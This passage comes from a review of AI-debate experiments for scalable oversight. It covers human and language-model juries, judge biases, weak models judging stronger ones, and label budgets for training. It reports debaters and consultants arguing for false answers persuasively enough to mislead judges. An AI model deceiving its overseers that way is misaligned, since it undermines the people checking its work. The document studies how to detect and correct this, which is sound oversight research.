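Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains, but most of this follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. For three independent judges, the probability of a correct majority is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which changes 1.5 times as fast as *p* when *p* is near one half. Individual accuracy rose by 13 points among the 216 people in the voting groups, so the formula predicts a rise of about 19.5 points for the majority, and the observed rise was 19.4. With only 72 groups, such a close match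 is partly luck, but there is no sign that the groups got more from the debates than their individual members had learned.

Majority voting also made accuracy before the debate look worse, because most judges were slightly more likely to be wrong than right at that point and voting amplifies such a tendency. A fairer measure of a jury's value is how much more accurate it is than its individual members after the debate. Three independent judges who are each right 58 per cent of the time would be right 62 per cent of the time by majority vote, a gain of 4 points for three times as many judgements.

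Weighting the votes by confidence added even less, producing 47 correct groups after the debate compared with 45 under ordinary voting. The gain was 14 groups under both rules. Confidence was somewhat informative, since people who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time. But consultancy raised confidence the most and did not raise accuracy, so a persuasive liar might gain more from a weighted vote than from an equal one.

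The jurors' beliefs mattered far more than the voting rule. Ordinary votes were right in 30 of the 36 groups where most members held the correct general belief, and in 15 of the 36 (42 per cent) where most held the mistaken one. Single judges with mistaken beliefs scored higher in the 92-person experiment, at 44 per cent. This fits the jury theorem, which predicts that adding more such judges would make the verdict less accurate.

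Discussion did not help either. Among the 127 people who talked to one another, six moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the mixed discussion, nine people moved to the right answer and six moved away. The mixed condition was a poor test of a jury because the two models defended opposite positions, so the human judge was in effect reading more of the debate.

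### Ten topics with the same kind of answer

All the claims within a topic shared a general question, so the study sampled only ten topics. If the gain from debate varied between topics with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gain would be at least 6.3 points. The 10-point gain would then not be clearly different from zero as an estimate for scientific topics in general.

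The topics also share a pattern that could make honesty look stronger than it is. In all ten, the true statement is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false one is that they have not. An honest debater could name the Concorde and the year it entered service, while the opponent had to argue that it didn't really count. Judges would have done well by trusting whichever side gave more detail, or by assuming that science was further along than they had thought. Each person saw only one debate and so couldn't have learned the pattern, but a balanced set would have included topics where the exciting claim is false, such as a claimed cure that doesn't exist.

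Carro and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts did not check the statements. One general statement, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, was counted as true, although that depends on what counts as an organ.

### Juries of language models

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgements from eight language models that were weaker than the debaters. The models usually knew the answers already, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. Without a planted belief, the models' accuracy changed as follows.

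| Judge | Before debate (per cent) | After debate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Much of the drop in the smallest models' accuracy came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83 per cent of the time when it read the correct side first and 42 per cent when it read that side second, and Gemma had a similar gap.

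To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers instructed models to believe either the true or the false general statement. Debate did not significantly change Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, which went from 91 to 93 per cent when the assigned belief was true and from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent when the belief was false. These results may reflect instruction-following more than persuasion, because the prompt told each model to answer from its assigned belief but also to revise that belief if the arguments were strong enough.

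Voting did little to correct shared errors in an experiment with juries of three or seven copies of Claude. The researchers gave a bare majority of each jury either the true or the false belief. After the debate, three-member juries were right 95 per cent of the time when the majority had started with the true belief and 12 per cent when it had started with the false one. Juries of seven did not do significantly better than juries of three.

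Discussion led the copies to conform. In juries of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those in the majority. When the jury had to agree, 54 per cent of minority judges gave way, and the accuracy of the group's verdict fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Minority judges with the true belief gave up right answers 26 per cent of the time, while those with the false belief corrected wrong answers 18 per cent of the time. This difference would be worrying for debate, but it could be due to chance.

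Juries of different models did better than juries of identical copies. In juries of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed juries from 58 to 64 per cent and lowered that of the identical copies from 51 to 48. This is the study's best evidence for the emphasis Voudouris and his co-authors place on diversity. However, the mixed juries also received different demographic personas and were more accurate from the start, so the experiment can't show which of these differences helped.

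### 507 people once, or 19 people many times

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements, each from a different person, so their sample had no clustering by judge. The New York group collected 413 judgements from judges who averaged about 22 sessions each. Those 413 are equivalent to about 290 independent judgements if the correlation between a judge's verdicts is 0.02, as the human debates suggested, and about 135 if it is 0.1.

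Having more participants did not make the estimate for each protocol more precise. Carro and colleagues spread their participants over five experiments, which left a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the accuracy of the 92 single judges. The margin for the 154 New York debates was about 6 points without adjusting for clustering. The larger group did make it possible to compare judges by prior belief, since each person brings only one set of beliefs to a topic and 19 people are too few to divide into groups.

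One judgement per person also can't measure judging skill. Some of the 53 people who were right after a debate were good judges and others were lucky, and only further sessions with the same people could show which were which. The experiment also couldn't show whether judges improve with practice or what they would have asked the debaters. The New York judges had repeated sessions in which they could practise and question the debaters, and the team could trace each error to the judge or the debaters. Michael and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for real supervision, in which skilled judges without domain expertise receive calibration training and continuous feedback. But the 19 participants were mostly competitive debaters and researchers, so we can't predict from their 84 per cent accuracy how a jury drawn from the public would do.

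Neither design was built to measure how often judges share errors, which determines whether a jury is worth having. A researcher could measure this by showing each of 50 finished debates to seven new judges, giving 350 judgements. If the judges are right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, six or more of the seven should be wrong on about 0.2 of the 50 debates, so even two such debates would be strong evidence of shared errors. If clever lies mislead most judges on a fifth of the questions, as in the earlier example, there should be about three such debates, and the chance of finding at least two would be roughly 85 per cent.

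## Language-model judges and cheap labels in place of people

A person needs minutes to judge a debate, while a language model can judge thousands without recruitment, training or fatigue. Researchers therefore often replace human judges with a model that is weaker than the debaters or can't see the text they are arguing about.

Whether a language model can replace a human judge depends on what the experiment is for. If the model is meant to represent a person, its verdicts are useful only as far as they predict what people would decide. But a developer may want a weak model to do the judging in practice, for example to reward a stronger model during training. In that case the weak model's accuracy matters, whether or not people would agree with it.

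### People and models on the same questions

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues had human and language-model judges answer the same 47 QuALITY questions without seeing the stories. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants. For every turn it wrote 16 arguments, and the team used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words.

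Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a referral-based platform, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits practised for a week on easier questions with feedback, then judged 24 hard ones without it. The team wanted a selection method that doesn't need an answer key, so they kept 21 judges and removed those who agreed least with the others or wrote poor explanations. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave almost the same order. This method could help find good judges in real supervision, but it would favour the wrong people on questions where most judges believe the same lie.

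The main test produced 953 judgements in four weeks. Each judge saw a question only once, as a debate or a consultancy, and either read a finished transcript or questioned the debaters or consultant. The team rotated these formats across judges and questions, which avoids the timing problem that weakened the New York experiment. Including training and pilots, the judges made 6,476 judgements in more than a thousand hours, which would have cost at least $35,000 in wages.

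| What the judge had | People right (per cent) | Models right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

Both human and model judges did best with debate and worst without help, and the gap between the two was 28 points for each group. But debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with models and only 10 with people. A researcher who used the model results to predict the human ones would have correctly expected debate to beat consultancy, but by more than twice the actual margin.

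The human lead of 10 points has a margin of error of about 5 if the judgements are independent. The lead matches the one the New York group found with human debaters, and the evidence is stronger because the sample is larger and the formats ran side by side. However, the 60 per cent baseline comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. With one session per question, the margin of error on the model figure of 54 per cent would be about 14 points, so the small gain from consultancy could be chance. Debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on a larger set of 400 questions.

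Letting judges ask questions during debates did not change human judges' accuracy, and it lowered model judges' accuracy. The human result is surprising because the New York group thought judges' questions had helped a lot in its pilots.

### Does a model's verdict predict a person's?

Similar average accuracy doesn't show that people and models get the same debates wrong. If people are right 88 per cent of the time and a model 76 per cent, they will agree on about 70 per cent of debates even if their errors are unrelated (0.88 × 0.76 + 0.12 × 0.24). If the model also gets every debate wrong that a person gets wrong, they will agree on 88 per cent. So if they agreed on 75 per cent, the model's verdicts would predict people's only slightly better than its accuracy alone would suggest.

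Khan and colleagues found several biases in their model judges. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments, so the team limited their length. It also sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and could be more than 98 per cent confident both times, so the team had the models judge each debate in both orders. The models were generally overconfident, while people judging debates were underconfident. Until the team rewrote the instructions, the model judge also gave invented quotations as much weight as genuine ones.

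Corrections like these make a model a better judge, but not necessarily a better predictor of people, who have biases of their own. The team also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the New York group's human debates. Its accuracy rose when it was trained to give the correct answer and fell when it was trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Training on correct answers suits a developer who needs accurate labels, but it removes the human mistakes that a model must reproduce to help an experimenter learn which lies fool people.

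Models and people also seem to differ in which debaters they find persuasive. The model judges rated a debater based on Claude 2.1 above one based on GPT-3.5-Turbo by 139 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to the Claude debater winning about 69 per cent of the debates between them. When people judged debates and consultancies with these two models, the results were nearly the same for both.

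Repeating the model's judgement doesn't make up for these differences. Taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same debate raised accuracy by 4 points, and further votes added nothing. A thousand verdicts by one model on one transcript therefore contain little more information than a few. Combining up to six human judgements on a question raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98. The comparison favours people, because each person read a newly generated debate on the question while the model reread one transcript.

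Model verdicts on new debates are more useful, but they can't replace many human ones. Suppose a researcher has 300 human judgements of different debates, plus a model's verdicts on those debates and on thousands more. The model's verdicts can show whether the 300 debates were unusually easy, and the researcher can correct for that. If *r* is the correlation between the person being right and the model being right on the same debate, the human judgements become worth

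300 / (1 − *r*²)

With *r* = 0.2 the 300 judgements are worth about 313, and with *r* = 0.5 they are worth 400. At accuracies of 88 and 76 per cent, *r* can't exceed about 0.66, so the 300 judgements are worth at most about 530, even with unlimited model verdicts.

### Nine tasks with model judges

QuALITY tests only one kind of gap between debaters and judge, where the judge can't see the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models in every role so that they could test nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions with images, and the judge had the same information as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

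Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time, and they also compared debate with the judge answering alone. Debate helped when the article was hidden from the judge, although judges who could read the article did better still. On the other tasks, debate gave judges somewhat weaker than the debaters a small advantage or none. This suggests that much of the benefit seen with QuALITY comes from debaters supplying facts the judge lacks, and less from the judge recognising bad arguments.

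The team also let the adviser choose its own answer. Judges then believed the adviser equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

The study used about 5 million model calls but only 128 questions per task, which is roughly 4,300 calls per question. Because model judges are cheap, researchers can test more protocols and judges, but this doesn't give them more questions with reliable answers.

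Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judge models' training had prepared them to answer questions directly, not to weigh a debate. If so, the weak results may be due to the models, and human judges might benefit more from debate. They suggested training models to judge debates and running studies with human judges for comparison.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

The judges in both 2024 studies are several generations old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also gave judges the same information as the debaters, but used harder tasks and newer models. It tested whether a weak model can label a stronger model's answers accurately enough to reward it, and did not use its judges as substitutes for people.

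One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. The weaker model then labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that software could check.

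Elasky and colleagues scored the labels by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a judge's "correct" labels that are right with the share of correct solutions the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for incorrect solutions. If 75 per cent of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution has an accuracy of 75 per cent but a macro-F1 of 43 per cent.

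The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1. It also shows how often judges who gave the right label had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of their written reasoning.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic (per cent) | Judge checked, with critic (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
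| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. With only five pairings, the study can't show which of these conditions matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models. The result also depends on the instructions, since a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points.

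This could explain the small gains in 2024, because a weak judge that repeats the critic's claims benefits little from a debate. But the protocols also differ, since the 2024 debaters had to take opposite sides while this critic could agree. Elasky and colleagues did not try to reconcile the two sets of results.

Further rounds of argument made little difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time as those who read the whole debate. A developer could therefore ask for one critique and stop. Human judges may need more than one round. Stopping after one round contributed to some of the wrong verdicts in the New York debates, and a person who can't program is less able to check a critic's claim than a model that can work through the code. The 2026 study had no human judges, so it doesn't show how people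 would do on these tasks.

### A fixed budget for labels

Developers can also replace some of their careful training labels with cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds. In their main experiments, a correct label cost ten times as much as a weak one, which is close to the ratio in time between a 20-minute judgement and a 90-second one.

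The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which had learned each task from 8,000 correctly labeled examples. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones. The tasks were two-way choices about text, such as whether an answer to a reading question is right. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three of these tasks.

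| Budget, in correct labels | Accuracy (per cent) | Weak share of all labels (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60 | 100 |
| 65 | 70 | 100 |
| 257 | 77 | 90 |
| 1,025 | 82 | 30 |
| 4,097 | 87 | 0 |

Buying only weak labels worked best with a very small budget, because a few dozen correct ones are too few to train the model. Buying only correct labels worked best with a large budget, and a mixture did better than either alone in between. The model learned roughly what the task was from the weak labels, and training on the correct ones then fixed some of its mistakes. The 90 per cent in the table makes weak labels look more important than they were, since they are so cheap that roughly half the money still went on correct ones. At a budget of 1,025, only about 4 per cent of the money went on weak labels.

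The cut-off points depend on the model. Llama-3 70B needed fewer correct labels than the 8B version, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent on a set of exam questions after only ten examples. Mallen and Belrose considered the evidence on scale weak, partly because they had less control over GPT-4o-mini's training. If the pattern holds, spending the money on a few careful labels will make more sense as models become more capable.

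They also tried buying correct labels for the examples on which the partly trained model was least certain. At a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Someone with both model and human judges could similarly send people only the debates on which the model is unsure. However, if the model were overconfident, people would not see some of its worst mistakes.

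The weak labels came from small models, not people. A small model that has learned a task from correct examples makes errors, but nobody is trying to mislead it. A hurried crowdworker may guess at random, and one who has just read a persuasive lie may be wrong in a consistent direction. A budget of 900 twenty-minute judgements would fall in the range where mixing worked best, but this result doesn't justify splitting the budget between crowdworkers and engaged judges. Mallen and Belrose thought it unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts.

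### Noise in training and noise in a test

The study measured how well a model learns from labels, and its results don't apply to judgements used to test a protocol. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong at random, a model trained on enough of them can still learn the right rule, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one among similar examples.

Collecting more judgements doesn't correct for randomly wrong verdicts when a protocol is tested against a fixed accuracy threshold. If a random 20 per cent of verdicts are reversed, a protocol with a true accuracy of 95 per cent will appear to be 77 per cent accurate, and will fail a 90 per cent threshold however large the sample. Random errors also shrink the measured gap between two protocols, as guessing does, but extra judgements can still show that the gap is real.

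Consistent labeling errors do the most damage in training. If the errors mostly favor long, confident answers, the model learns to write such answers, and more labels with the same error reinforce the habit. In an experiment with human judges, this pattern would be a valuable finding because it reveals a weakness in the protocol. If a model judge shows it, the experimenter can't tell whether people would make the same mistake.

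Accuracy weights approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one equally. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving wrong answers is worse in training, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Where debate helped in their study, it cut wrong approvals by 7 to 10 points and left wrong rejections about the same. But wrong rejections also do harm if they are consistent, since a judge who always rejects correct answers that are hard to follow would train the model to avoid them.

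### Screening with models, confirming with people

Researchers can use model judges to compare many versions of a protocol, then test the most promising ones with human judges in small pilots. They can then test the final choice on new questions in a larger human experiment.

Khan and colleagues used model judges to rate 20 versions of their debaters in a tournament. Over five weeks they also ran seven small experiments with people, partly to check debaters that had looked promising in the tournament. When people judged finished transcripts, their accuracy was between 86 and 92 per cent in every experiment, including the final one. The team later tested two debaters that the models had rated lower, and people were less accurate with both. The model ratings had therefore correctly placed the stronger debater above the other two, although they exaggerated the difference between the two weaker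 ones.

Screening with a language model before testing on people saves time but can miss versions that work. Suppose a team has 20 versions of debate, of which four would raise people's accuracy from 74 to 84 per cent and the rest would have no effect. Testing all 20 on people, with 256 judgements each and a shared control group, takes about 1,800 hours at 20 minutes per judgement, and should find about three of the four. If a model screen passes 60 per cent of the versions that help people and 25 per cent of the others, about six go on to human testing, which takes about 630 hours and should find about two of the four. If the screen instead picked six versions at random, the team should find only about one.

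Screening protocols with model judges can lead to two kinds of mistake, and later tests with people correct only one of them. Those tests catch a version that helps models but not people, though some judging time is wasted. This could happen with a rule that stops the judge from favouring whichever answer comes first, if people hardly have that bias. But the screen rejects a version that helps people but not models before any person tests it, so nobody learns of the loss. For example, a team that had screened debate with most of the weaker models in the study by Carro and colleagues would have dropped it, even though it helped people.

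The team can reduce this risk by using judges from several model families and rejecting only versions that fail with all of them. It should first check how well each judge does without debate, because debate can do little to improve a model's answers to questions it has already seen in training. The team can also run the screen on old experiments with known human results. The screen is too strict if the model judges would have rejected protocols that helped people.

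Testing a few rejected versions on people is a more direct but weak check. In the invented example, the screen rejects about 14 versions, one or two of which would have helped. Three picked at random would include a helpful one only about a third of the time. The team would do better to pick versions with features that people may need more than models do, such as shorter arguments, a chance to ask questions, or another round of replies.
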